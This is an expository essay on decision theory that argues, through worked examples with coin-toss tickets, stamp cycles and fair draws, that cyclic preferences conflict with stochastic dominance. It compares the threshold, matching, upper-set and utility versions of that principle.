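# Stochastic dominance and the case against intransitive preferences

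## Preferences, lotteries and dominance

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences ought to fit together and how they ought to guide choice when outcomes are uncertain. Stochastic dominance is one of its basic principles. Roughly, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gives better results with the same probabilities. Decision theorists widely accept this principle, including many who disagree about how much risk a sensible person should take.

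Most philosophers hold that rational preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A minority think that a rational person can instead prefer C to A, so that the preferences run in a circle. One argument against this minority is that such preferences conflict with stochastic dominance. The argument requires a few terms and some arithmetic with coin tosses.

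### Outcomes, states, acts and lotteries

An outcome is a final result, described to include everything about it that the agent cares about. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent neither controls nor knows in advance. An act is an option that assigns an outcome to each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The columns below are states, the rows are acts and the cells are outcomes.

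| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable walk | miserable wet walk |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable walk | comfortable walk |

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 1/4, walking without an umbrella is a lottery with a 3/4 chance of a very comfortable walk and a 1/4 chance of a miserable wet one.

A lottery contains less information than an act. A bet that pays $10 on heads and a bet that pays $10 on tails are different acts because they pay in different states, but if the coin is fair, both give the same lottery, an even chance of $10. Much of the dispute over cyclic preferences is about whether the difference between two acts that give the same lottery can ever matter to a rational agent.

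### Ways of ranking two things

A person weakly prefers one thing to another if she judges it at least as good. She strictly prefers tea to coffee if she judges tea at least as good as coffee but does not judge coffee at least as good as tea. She is indifferent between two things if she judges each at least as good as the other, as most people do with two $10 notes.

Two things can also be unranked, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are incomplete. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of a choice between careers in law and poetry. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and the person choosing has no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment. If she were indifferent between the careers, an extra dollar of salary would make her prefer law, but if they are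 unranked, it may not.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Someone who ranks fruit by taste alone, with bananas above apples and apples above peaches, should rank bananas above peaches. Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle, as when a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A.

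A weak cycle is a circle of "at least as good as" judgements in which only one needs to be a strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a standard example with 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. The drinker cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the unsweetened first cup to the very sweet last one.

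### Dominance when the prizes are money

Suppose that someone may have one of three tickets, and that a fair coin decides what each ticket pays.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $4 | $2 |
| Blue | $3 | $1 |
| Green | $1 | $3 |

Red pays more than Blue however the coin lands. Statewise dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if the agent prefers its outcome in every state of the world. The principle doesn't depend on probabilities, so someone who suspected the coin of bias would have the same reason to take Red over Blue. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, explains why so few people dispute reasoning of this kind. Evaluating a gamble means weighing the ways it might turn out well against the ways it might turn out badly. Every point in favour of Blue is at least as strong a point in favour of Red, so the agent should prefer Red however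 they weigh these points.

Green has the same prizes as Blue, with heads and tails swapped. Under the relabelling principle, moving an act's outcomes to other, equally probable states does not make the act better. Russell uses a slightly stronger claim, that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, which implies that Blue and Green are equally good.

The holder of Blue knows that she will no longer be indifferent after the toss. She will be glad to have Blue if the coin lands heads and will wish she had Green if it lands tails. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a case with this structure and conclude that she should still be indifferent beforehand, because knowing that she will prefer one of the tickets, but not which one, gives her no reason to favour either. The principle also holds for a gambler who enjoys winning on heads. For her, $3 on heads and $3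 on tails are different outcomes, since an outcome includes everything she cares about, so the swap has changed the prizes. Some philosophers reject the principle for outcomes that are incomparable or infinitely valuable, but neither complication arises with a few dollars.

That leaves Red and Green, the pair of gambles Francis and Gustafsson use to introduce stochastic dominance. Statewise dominance does not settle this choice, because Red pays more on heads ($4 against $1) but less on tails ($2 against $3). The comparison looks different if one ignores the coin and asks how likely each gamble is to pay at least a given amount.

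| Chance of getting at least | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100% | 100% |
| $2 | 100% | 50% |
| $3 | 50% | 50% |
| $4 | 50% | 0% |

For every amount of money, Red is at least as likely as Green to pay that much or more, and it is more likely to do so for $2 and $4. When one money lottery compares with another in this way, it stochastically dominates the other, and the principle of stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer it.

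The two simpler ideas support the principle. Red is better than Blue by statewise dominance, and Blue is exactly as good as Green because the two give the same lottery. So Red is better than Green. This last step itself assumes transitivity, but for the tickets rather than the prizes.

The same reasoning covers lotteries that differ only in the chance of a single prize. In Russell's example, one gamble wins a scooter if a card from a shuffled deck is red, and another wins the scooter if the card is a club. The red-card gamble does not dominate the other state by state, because only the other gamble wins if the card is a club. But diamonds and clubs are equally likely, and the red-card gamble wins whenever a gamble on diamonds would.

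Stochastic dominance leaves many choices open, which helps to explain why it is widely accepted. For example, one ticket might offer an even chance of $10 or $1, and another an even chance of $3 or $2. The first is more likely to pay at least $4, but the second is more likely to pay at least $2, so neither dominates. A bold person can take the first and a cautious person the second without either violating the principle.

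For money, the table of thresholds and the swapping of prizes always give the same verdict. This follows from a mathematical result that Russell cites for any outcomes that real numbers can represent. One lottery does at least as well as another at every threshold exactly when some pair of acts yields the two lotteries and the first lottery's act is at least as good as the other in every state. This equivalence can fail for other kinds of outcome, and then the exact wording of the principle matters.

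### Why some philosophers defend cyclic preferences

The most discussed case for cyclic preferences comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), he imagines a man who agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each setting adds too little current for him to feel the increase. The dial starts at 0. Once a week he may either leave it where it is or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. At the start of every week he can also try out different settings and compare them before the dial goes back to its previous position.

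Between any two neighbouring settings, the man prefers the higher one, because he feels no worse there and has another $10,000 to spend. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart, and high on the dial he is in serious pain. At 1,000 he has collected $10,000,000, and in White's (2017) treatment of the case he would return all of it to have the device off. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The cycle has 1,001 outcomes, each consisting of a setting and the money he has on reaching it.

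Ignorance explains the cycle poorly, because the weekly experiments let the man find out what the high settings are like long before he reaches them. It is also hard to find a mistake in any single step, since each one gains him $10,000 and he can't tell that he is any less comfortable. Quinn thinks most people are in a similar position in some part of life, and mentions those who like to eat but also care about their appearance.

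Critics reply that a man who thought about where the steps lead would revise some of his preferences between neighbouring settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general doubt. Such examples may show that actual people have cyclic preferences, but it does not follow that an ideally rational agent could have them.

Baumann (2022) gives a case in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that does not rely on imperceptible differences. Fred can buy a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter, and he does not like saltimbocca enough to pay it, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

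Baumann assigns numbers to the comparisons between dishes, not to the dishes themselves. Each step up the menu gains 0.3 for taste and loses 0.001 for money, a net gain of 0.299. Going from the saltimbocca back to the pizza loses 0.6 for taste and gains 0.799 for money, a net gain of 0.199. Fred therefore sees all three moves as improvements. The taste figures add up, so the cycle comes entirely from the money, where a difference of $4 matters to Fred far more than twice as much as a difference of $2. Baumann accepts this cycle but not every cycle. He thinks someone who cared only about taste and still ranked three fruits in a cycle would be irrational.

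Larry Temkin reaches a related view about which outcomes are better, rather than which ones a person prefers. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) argues that the factors relevant to judging an outcome, and the weight they deserve, may depend on what it is compared with. His example starts with two years of torture. Each step makes the pain slightly milder and two, three or five times as long, until it amounts to one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life. Most people think each step is a change for the worse, yet they think the mosquito bites are far better than the torture. From informally questioning lecture audiences, Temkin estimates that over 95% of people agree with each judgement. He used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that people cannot keep both judgements and transitivity, and that giving up any of the three has serious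 drawbacks.

The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how he would answer cases where an option's ranking seems to depend on what it is compared with. If the alternatives affect how the agent sees an option, a full description of the option should include them; otherwise, its desirability should stay the same. In Fred's case, pizza in place of spaghetti and pizza in place of saltimbocca might be two different outcomes, in which case his preferences would not form a cycle. Baumann objects that descriptions this fine protect transitivity by preventing it from applying, since no outcome appears in two comparisons if each comparison has its own pair of outcomes.

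Besides the familiar worry that a trader could exploit cyclic preferences to drain an agent's money, such preferences make it hard to compare risky options. The threshold table for the Red and Green tickets works because dollar amounts lie on a single scale, so "at least $3" covers $3 and every larger amount. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no such scale, because each outcome is better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one. She can still compare any two outcomes, or two acts within a single state, but it is unclear what it would mean for one lottery over these outcomes to be better than another.

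## The argument that cyclic preferences contradict stochastic dominance

An agent with cyclic preferences can't rank prizes on the scale that a threshold table needs, but she can still compare lotteries by pairing their prizes. For example, Red beats Green when $4 is paired with $3 and $2 with $1. She only needs a preference between the two prizes in each pair. But she can often pair the same prizes differently and get the opposite answer.

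### Two lotteries over fruit

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She has to choose between lottery I, which gives an even chance of apples or pears, and lottery II, which gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. Since all four prizes have the same probability, she can pair either prize from lottery I with either prize from lottery II.

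| | Lottery I | Lottery II | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | apples | oranges | apples |
| | pears | grapes | pears |
| Second pairing | apples | grapes | grapes |
| | pears | oranges | oranges |

In the first pairing, lottery I has the better prize both times, so stochastic dominance requires her to prefer lottery I. In the second, lottery II has the better prize both times, so the same principle requires her to prefer lottery II. (Carlsmith later noted that he had misstated the principle, but the example survives the correction.)

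This result is worse for her than the cycle she started with. A person can act on cyclic preferences, at least when she has two options at a time. She takes apples over oranges, oranges over pears, and so on round the cycle. But she cannot strictly prefer lottery I to lottery II and also strictly prefer lottery II to lottery I, because that is a contradiction. Carlsmith compares it to deciding both to buy a suit and not to buy it.

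The argument also avoids a weakness of the money pump, the better-known case against cyclic preferences. A money pump is a series of trades, each in line with the agent's preferences, that leaves her with what she started with but less money. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she owns A, a trader can charge her a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Carlsmith used to like this argument a lot and now likes it less. An agent who sees the trades coming can decide in advance which option to end up with and refuse to trade further. An agent who doesn't may lose a few dollars, but she may think keeping preferences she cares about is worth the money.

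Neither reply helps her with the fruit, because she makes a single choice between two lotteries, with no trader and no later offers to foresee. Carlsmith imagines someone with little respect for principles shrugging and saying she will pick whichever lottery she wants, and he asks which one that is. He expects anyone who applies cyclic preferences to all her decisions, rather than just patching the cases other people point out, to face many more conflicts of this kind.

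### Huemer's argument from combinations

Carlsmith took the idea from the philosopher Michael Huemer, whose own argument doesn't involve lotteries. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) compares three possible populations. World A contains one million very happy people, each with a welfare of 100. World A+ contains the same people, each with a welfare of 101, and 99 million others with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. World Z contains the same 100 million people as A+, each with a welfare of 3.

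A+ seems better than A, because the original million are happier and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because welfare is more equal and higher in total. But most people think A is better than Z. These three judgements form a cycle. Huemer accepts the first two judgements and transitivity, and concludes that Z is better than A.

His defence of transitivity includes an argument with two premises. The first, Asymmetry, is that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x. The second, Dominance, is about four states of affairs. If x1 is better than y1, x2 is better than y2, and there are "no evaluatively significant relationships among any of these states", then x1 and x2 together are better than y1 and y2 together. For example, if a Honda is better than a Ford, California is a better place to live than Texas, and the choice of car has no bearing on the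 choice of where to live, then it is better to have a Honda and live in California than to have a Ford and live in Texas.

Suppose that A, B, C and D are unrelated goods, and that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Having both A and C is better than having both B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D is also better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. This violates Asymmetry. The pairings are the same as in the fruit example, with A as apples, B as oranges, C as pears and D as grapes.

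Huemer's agent gets both A and C, whereas Carlsmith's gets only one of them. Huemer's version therefore involves no probabilities, and nobody can escape it by having unusual attitudes to risk. But two things that a person has together can affect each other's value, which is why Dominance needs its third condition. For example, someone who would enjoy apples or pears alone might dislike them together in a fruit salad. This cannot matter in lottery I, because the agent never eats both.

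The third condition also makes the argument hard to apply to the cycles that philosophers defend. Quinn's self-torturer cannot have his dial at 0 and at 2 at the same time, and worlds A and Z cannot both come about. But a chance device can settle which dial position he gets, and one can compare gambles over whole populations. Temkin could raise a different difficulty. He argues that the factors relevant to judging an outcome depend on what it is compared with. If he is right, the four states of affairs may be related in a way that Dominance excludes. Goodrich (2016), in *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than*, calls Huemer's objection powerful but concludes that people who deny transitivity have a plausible response to it.

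### A lottery that is better than itself

The fruit example has four prizes, but three are enough. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is in a draw with three equally likely tickets, one for each prize. She can leave the prizes where they are or move each one to the next ticket, with the last prize moving to the first ticket.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
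| Original draw | A | B | C |
| Shifted draw | C | A | B |

The shifted draw gives her C instead of A on ticket 1, A instead of B on ticket 2, and B instead of C on ticket 3. She prefers the shifted draw's prize on every ticket. Yet both draws give her a one-third chance of each prize, so they are the same lottery. If pairing the prizes in this way is enough for stochastic dominance, the lottery dominates itself, and she has to prefer it to itself.

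Baumann's restaurant example shows that this can happen with a cycle that looks quite sensible. Suppose Fred draws a ticket for one of the three dishes and pays its menu price. A waiter offers to change the tickets so that the pizza ticket brings spaghetti, the spaghetti ticket brings saltimbocca, and the saltimbocca ticket brings pizza. Fred prefers the new dish on every ticket, but he has the same chance of each dish at the same price as before.

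The argument works for a cycle of any length. For Quinn's self-torturer, the draw would have 1,001 tickets, each giving a different setting of the dial and the money that goes with it. The shift would raise the setting on every ticket by one, except that 1,000 would go back to 0. He would prefer the new outcome on every ticket, but his chance of ending up at any given setting would still be 1 in 1,001.

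Rearranging the prizes of a fair draw can improve every ticket for someone only if her preferences among the prizes contain a cycle, so this never happens when her preferences are transitive. If she ranks a finite number of prizes without a cycle, there is at least one prize to which she prefers none of the others. The ticket that carries this prize cannot improve, because she will not prefer the prize that replaces it.

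### The Easy Lottery

In Timothy Luke Williamson's thesis (2021), the agent must decide whether to pay for the shift. In his case, the Easy Lottery, she is in a fair draw with three tickets and can pay a dollar to permute the prizes. Suppose she is the stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay more than a dollar for any of these improvements.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
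|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pay | A | B | C |
| Pay | C, less $1 | A, less $1 | B, less $1 |

By statewise dominance, she should pay. She prefers C less a dollar to A, A less a dollar to B, and B less a dollar to C, so paying gives her an outcome she prefers whichever ticket comes up. But by the relabelling principle, the shift alone does not make the draw better, so she has no reason to spend a dollar on it.

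The contradiction arises even if the shift is free, though the fee makes it easier to see. Statewise dominance implies that the shifted draw is better than the original, while the relabelling principle implies that it is not. The collector can therefore keep her cyclic preferences only if she rejects one of the two principles.

Together, these two principles imply that the Red ticket ranks above the Green one, so someone who rejects stochastic dominance can still keep either principle, and with it part of what made stochastic dominance attractive.

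Separating the two principles also shows why the three-ticket draw is a better argument than the fruit example. Suppose a coin decides the prizes in Carlsmith's example, and lottery I gives apples on heads and pears on tails. Either of two acts could produce lottery II.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery I | apples | pears |
| Lottery II, first act | oranges | grapes |
| Lottery II, second act | grapes | oranges |

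Statewise dominance implies that lottery I is better than the first act and worse than the second. The relabelling principle implies that neither act is better than the other. These claims contradict each other only if we also assume that the second act is better than the first because it is better than lottery I, which is better than the first. This assumption is transitivity applied to acts instead of fruit, and someone who rejects transitivity for fruit may well reject it here too. The three-ticket case doesn't have this gap, because the two principles conflict directly about the original draw and the shifted one, without a third act.

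The collector has strong reason to follow each principle. The reason to pay is that she knows before the draw that, if she doesn't, she will wish she had, whichever ticket comes up. If ticket 1 comes up, she will be holding A and would gladly give a dollar to exchange it for C. If ticket 2 comes up, she will want to exchange B for A, and if ticket 3 comes up, she will want to exchange C for B.

One reason to keep the dollar is that she has a one-third chance of each stamp whether or not she pays. After the first payment, the tickets carry C, A and B. If the organiser repeats the offer, statewise dominance requires her to pay again, and the tickets then carry B, C and A. A third payment restores the original order of A, B and C, and she has spent $3 before anyone draws a ticket. This is a money pump, and she could avoid it by planning ahead and refusing the second or third offer. But she would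 still have paid the first dollar for the same chances she already had.

Anyone who defends the cycle must therefore explain why one of these arguments is mistaken. Some theories compare lotteries by their probabilities alone and reject statewise dominance, so they imply that she may keep her dollar. Others compare acts state by state and reject the relabelling principle, so they imply that she should pay.

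### Whether a prize changes inside a lottery

A defender of cyclic preferences can accept both principles and still resist the argument by saying that a prize changes when it becomes part of a lottery. Winning apples when one might have won pears may bring relief or disappointment that simply being given apples does not. If so, a person's preferences between fruits she gets for certain do not settle how she ranks fruits she wins, and we cannot infer from her cyclic preferences how she ranks lotteries I and II.

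For some people, winning apples and being given them are different outcomes, but only because they care how they got the apples. The argument needs just one person with cyclic preferences who does not care. The collector may want the stamps for her album and not care how she got them. The self-torturer feels the same current whether he turned the dial himself or a random draw set it. To protect all cyclic preferences this way, their defender would have to claim that rationality requires everyone who has them to care how they get their prizes. It is hard to see what could support such a requirement.

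Even for people who do care about what they might have won, the objection works better against the fruit example than against the three-ticket draw. Apples and oranges come from different lotteries, so someone who wins an apple has missed something different from someone who wins an orange. The original and shifted draws offer the same prizes with the same chances. A collector who wins A in either draw could have won B or C instead, so any disappointment about what she might have won is the same in both.

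Her outcomes are then "A, won in an even draw for A, B and C" and the corresponding descriptions of B and C. If her preferences among these three outcomes are still cyclic, the argument still applies. Otherwise it does not, but only because she no longer has cyclic preferences over the prizes in this draw.

A stronger version of the objection does block the argument. Perhaps she cares what the same ticket would have won if she had chosen the other draw. In the original draw, she wins A on ticket 1, which would have won C in the shifted draw. In the shifted draw, she wins A on ticket 2, which would have won B in the original draw. If "A when I could have had C" and "A when I could have had B" are different outcomes, then the two draws have no outcome in common, and the relabelling principle does not apply to them.

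But describing outcomes in this way also removes the cycle that the objection was meant to protect. By the standard just applied to the tickets, the A that the collector chooses over B when no lottery is involved is a different outcome from the A that she turns down for C, because the alternatives differ. The same goes for B and for C. Her three preferences then rank three separate pairs containing six different outcomes, so they do not form a cycle.

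Broome would use the same device to defend transitivity, and Baumann complained that it protects the principle by preventing it from ever applying. Carlsmith raises a similar worry through an imagined agent with cyclic preferences, who suspects that her opponent will reinterpret outcomes until transitivity has no content. If her complaint is fair, she cannot redescribe the prizes herself when someone offers her a lottery. To have a cycle at all, she needs A to be the same outcome in all her comparisons, and A is then also the same outcome on ticket 1 and ticket 2.

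## Which wording of the principle the argument needs

In the three-ticket draw, statewise dominance conflicts with the relabelling principle. This conflict becomes a contradiction with stochastic dominance only if the wording of stochastic dominance includes both principles. Philosophers and economists word stochastic dominance in several ways, and the most common wording is compatible with a strict cycle.

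### A faulty wording and its repair

In the original wording of the principle in Carlsmith's essay, lottery A is better than lottery B if, for every possible outcome of B, A gives a better outcome with at least the same probability. A reader replied with a counterexample, in which the numbers measure how good each outcome is for the agent.

| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest lottery | 0 | 1 |
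| Reckless lottery | 2 | −100 |

The modest lottery gives 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. For each of these outcomes, the reckless lottery gives something better, 2, with the same probability. Carlsmith's wording therefore implies that the reckless lottery is better, even though it also gives −100 with probability 1/2. The error is using the 2 twice, once against the 0 and once against the 1, which leaves the −100 out of the comparison.

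The reader also suggested repairing the principle by requiring each outcome of the worse lottery to have a better outcome of its own in the other lottery, so that no outcome is used twice. Since each partner must be at least as probable as the outcome it is paired with, the probabilities in each pair must then be equal. If an outcome with a 30% chance had a partner with a 40% chance, the remaining outcomes of the worse lottery would have a 70% chance between them, but only 60% would be left for their partners.

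This repaired wording is enough for the argument against cyclic preferences, because the shift in the three-ticket draw exchanges whole prizes that have equal chances. But it is too narrow as a general principle. Getting $3 for certain is plainly better than an even chance of $1 or $2, yet the wording doesn't cover this case, because the single outcome of $3 can't be paired with two outcomes.

The remedy is to pair portions of probability instead of whole outcomes. One can split the certain $3 into two portions, each with probability 1/2, and pair one with the $1 and the other with the $2. In a less tidy example, one lottery gives $4 with probability 2/3 and $1 otherwise, while another gives an even chance of $3 or $1. The table below shows how much probability goes to each pair.

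| | $3 (probability 1/2) | $1 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (probability 2/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $1 (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 |

The rows add up to the probabilities of the $4 lottery, and the columns add up to those of the $3 lottery. In this pairing, the $4 lottery never pays less than the $3 lottery, and it pays more with probability 2/3. Under the matching version of stochastic dominance, one lottery is better than another if their probabilities can be paired off in this way, so that the first lottery's outcome is never worse and sometimes better.

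The matching version requires only that "some" pairing of outcomes exist, and this pairing need not describe how the two lotteries are actually connected. The verdict is the same whether one lottery depends on a die and the other on a coin, or both depend on the same shuffled deck. The matching version therefore includes the relabelling principle, because it lets one rearrange the outcomes before comparing them. It then applies statewise dominance to the rearranged outcomes, pair by pair.

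One pairing of outcomes that shows dominance is enough, even if other pairings do not show it. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a case that fits the choice between law and poetry. Suppose the agent would prefer either career with a small raise to the same career without it, but a small raise does not settle how the two careers compare. An even chance of either career with the raise dominates an even chance of either career without it. Pairing law with law and poetry with poetry shows this, even though pairing law with the raise against poetry without it does not.

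### Four versions that agree on ranked outcomes

The threshold tables for money use a different version of the principle, and two more are common in mathematics and economics. Each row below gives the condition for lottery P to be at least as good as lottery Q.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Threshold | For every outcome x, P has at least as high a chance as Q of giving something at least as good as x. |
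| Matching | There is a way to pair off the probabilities so that P's outcome is never worse than Q's. |
| Upper-set | For every upward-closed set of outcomes, P has at least as high a chance as Q of giving an outcome in the set. |
| Utility | Every increasing utility function gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q. |

A set of outcomes is upward-closed if, for every outcome in it, it also contains everything at least as good. "Three dollars or more" is an example. An increasing utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for outcomes the agent is indifferent between. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these numbers.

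Each version also has a strict form, under which the agent should prefer P. In this form, the threshold version requires P to have a higher chance for some x, and the upper-set version requires a higher chance for some set. The matching version requires P's outcome to be better in some pair with positive probability, and the utility version requires P to have a higher expected utility on every increasing function.

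If an agent ranks a finite number of outcomes completely and transitively, all four versions give the same verdicts. Suppose the outcomes of P and Q can be paired so that P's is never worse than Q's. Then whenever Q's outcome falls in an upward-closed set, P's does too, so P has at least as high a chance of giving an outcome in that set. The matching version's condition therefore implies the upper-set version's. It also implies the threshold version's, because when preferences are transitive, the set of outcomes at least as good as x is upward-closed.

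To get from thresholds back to a matching, we can lay out each lottery's probabilities along its own line, one unit long, from the best outcome to the worst, and pair the points that lie opposite each other. In the example with $4 and $3, $4 lies opposite $3 for half of the line and opposite $1 for the next sixth, and $1 lies opposite $1 for the rest. This is the pairing in the table. If P does at least as well as Q at every threshold, the outcomes that meet any given threshold stretch at least as far along P's line as along Q's, so P's outcome is never worse than the one opposite it.

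The utility version agrees with the others because one can build up utility in steps. Take the Red ticket, an even chance of $4 or $2, and the Green ticket, an even chance of $1 or $3. Let the utility of $1 be 0, and let utility rise by a from $1 to $2, by b from $2 to $3 and by c from $3 to $4, where a, b and c are all positive. A ticket's expected utility is then

a × (chance of at least $2) + b × (chance of at least $3) + c × (chance of at least $4).

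This comes to a + b/2 + c/2 for Red and a/2 + b/2 for Green. Red is ahead by a/2 + c/2, whatever the size of the steps. Conversely, if Green had a higher chance than Red of reaching some threshold, a utility function that rises almost entirely at that threshold would put Green ahead.

Russell proves more generally that, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the matching and upper-set versions agree on any transitive preferences, even incomplete ones. Probability theorists call a result of this kind Strassen's theorem. But Russell's proofs and the simpler arguments above assume that the outcomes are ordered, and the outcomes in a preference cycle can't be ordered from best to worst.

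### What each version implies about a strict cycle

Suppose the stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and consider lotteries whose only prizes are these three stamps. Under the threshold version, getting A for certain compares with getting B for certain as follows.

| Threshold | Stamps at least as good | A for certain | B for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and C | 100% | 0% |
| B | A and B | 100% | 100% |
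| C | B and C | 0% | 100% |

A does better at the first threshold and B does better at the last, so neither dominates the other, even though she prefers A to B.

The same holds for any two different lotteries over the stamps. B is the only stamp worse than A, so reaching threshold A means not getting B. Likewise, reaching threshold B means not getting C, and reaching threshold C means not getting A. If lottery P does at least as well as lottery Q at all three thresholds, P's chance of each stamp is no higher than Q's. But each lottery's chances add up to 100%, so P and Q must be the same lottery. The threshold version therefore never ranks one stamp lottery above another, and the collector can accept it without giving up her cycle. It also doesn't rank the two fruit lotteries if apples are unranked against pears and oranges against grapes, because each lottery then has a 50% chance of reaching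 every threshold.

Under the matching version, two lotteries can dominate each other. In the example below, one lottery is an even chance of A or B, and the other is an even chance of B or C.

| | A-or-B lottery | B-or-C lottery | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | A | B | A |
| | B | C | B |
| Second pairing | A | C | C |
| | B | B | neither |

The first pairing implies that the A-or-B lottery is better. In the second pairing, the B-or-C lottery is never worse and is better half the time, so the matching version implies that the B-or-C lottery is better, which contradicts the first result.

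The contradiction also arises when the chances are unequal. Suppose a lottery gives a 98% chance of A, a 1% chance of B and a 1% chance of C. It can be paired with itself so that A is matched with B 1% of the time, B with C 1%, C with A 1%, and A with A the remaining 97%. The first outcome in each pair is then better than the second with a probability of 3% and never worse, so the lottery dominates itself. The same method works for every lottery that gives each of the three stamps some chance.

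Under the upper-set version, an upward-closed set that contains A must also contain C, which she prefers to A, and then B, which she prefers to C. The only upward-closed sets are therefore the set of all three stamps and the empty set. Every lottery has a 100% chance of an outcome in the full set and a 0% chance of one in the empty set, so all lotteries tie. The strict form then ranks no lottery above any other. The weak form still conflicts with her preferences, because it implies that B for certain is at least as good as A for certain, and she prefers A to B.

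The utility version is even less useful. An increasing utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. No function can do this, so the version provides no test. Read literally, it ranks every lottery above every other, because any statement about all members of an empty class is trivially true. We could also allow functions that sometimes give a preferred outcome an equal number, but never a lower one. In a cycle, such a function must give all three stamps the same number, so all the lotteries tie again.

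Advocates of the argument therefore cannot rely on the wide acceptance of stochastic dominance alone; they also need a reason to prefer the matching version. Russell describes the threshold version as the usual definition, and someone who has accepted that version only for money has not accepted anything that rules out a strict cycle.

### A cycle with a tie

The threshold version does conflict with some intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C but being indifferent between A and C.

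| Threshold | Outcomes at least as good | A for certain | C for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and C | 100% | 100% |
| B | A and B | 100% | 0% |
| C | A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

A does better than C at threshold B and equally well at the other two. The threshold version therefore requires her to prefer A to C, but she is indifferent between them. This conflict arises between two certain outcomes, without any gamble.

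When outcomes are certain, the threshold version ranks x above y only if x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, and also at least as good as something else. In this example, C is at least as good as A and C, while A is at least as good as A, B and C, so it ranks A above C. In the strict cycle, A is at least as good as A and B, B is at least as good as B and C, and C is at least as good as C and A. None of these pairs contains another, so it ranks no stamp above another.

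The rule also shows why only a tie can cause this kind of trouble. Any outcome y is at least as good as itself, so if the rule ranks x above y, x must be at least as good as y. The threshold version therefore never reverses a strict preference between two certain outcomes, but it can rank one above the other when the agent is indifferent between them.

The threshold version can fail to reflect a preference, though. In the example with the tie, it doesn't rank B above C, although the agent prefers B, because C reaches threshold A and B does not. More generally, the threshold version ranks lotteries by comparing numbers, and "at least as large a number" is transitive, so the ranking is transitive whatever the agent's preferences are. It therefore cannot reproduce a cycle, and must either leave some of the pairs in the cycle unranked or contradict one of the agent's judgements.

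### Failures of the threshold version without a cycle

A defender of strict cycles might still say that the threshold version fully captures stochastic dominance. Russell gives reasons to reject that claim, and they don't depend on cyclic preferences.

In Russell's first case, Inga is choosing a café to write in. She wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, and does not rank one against the other. The Percolator offers both whenever it is open, but there is a one-third chance that it will be closed and she will get neither. Quixote's is always open. It has a one-third chance of offering both, a one-third chance of good coffee in a crowded room and a one-third chance of burnt coffee in a relaxed one.

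| Chance of something at least as good as | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good coffee only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Relaxed atmosphere only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

According to the threshold version, Inga should prefer the Percolator. But suppose getting one of the two is much better for her than getting neither, and getting both is only slightly better than getting one. Then Quixote's seems the better choice.

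She also cares about getting at least one of the two things she wants, a standard the table omits. Quixote's always meets it, while the Percolator meets it only two-thirds of the time. The standard is not among the thresholds because no single outcome represents it, but the outcomes that meet it form an upward-closed set. The upper-set version therefore doesn't rank the Percolator above Quixote's. The matching version doesn't either, because the Percolator has a one-third chance of giving her neither thing, and Quixote's has no outcome that bad to pair with it.

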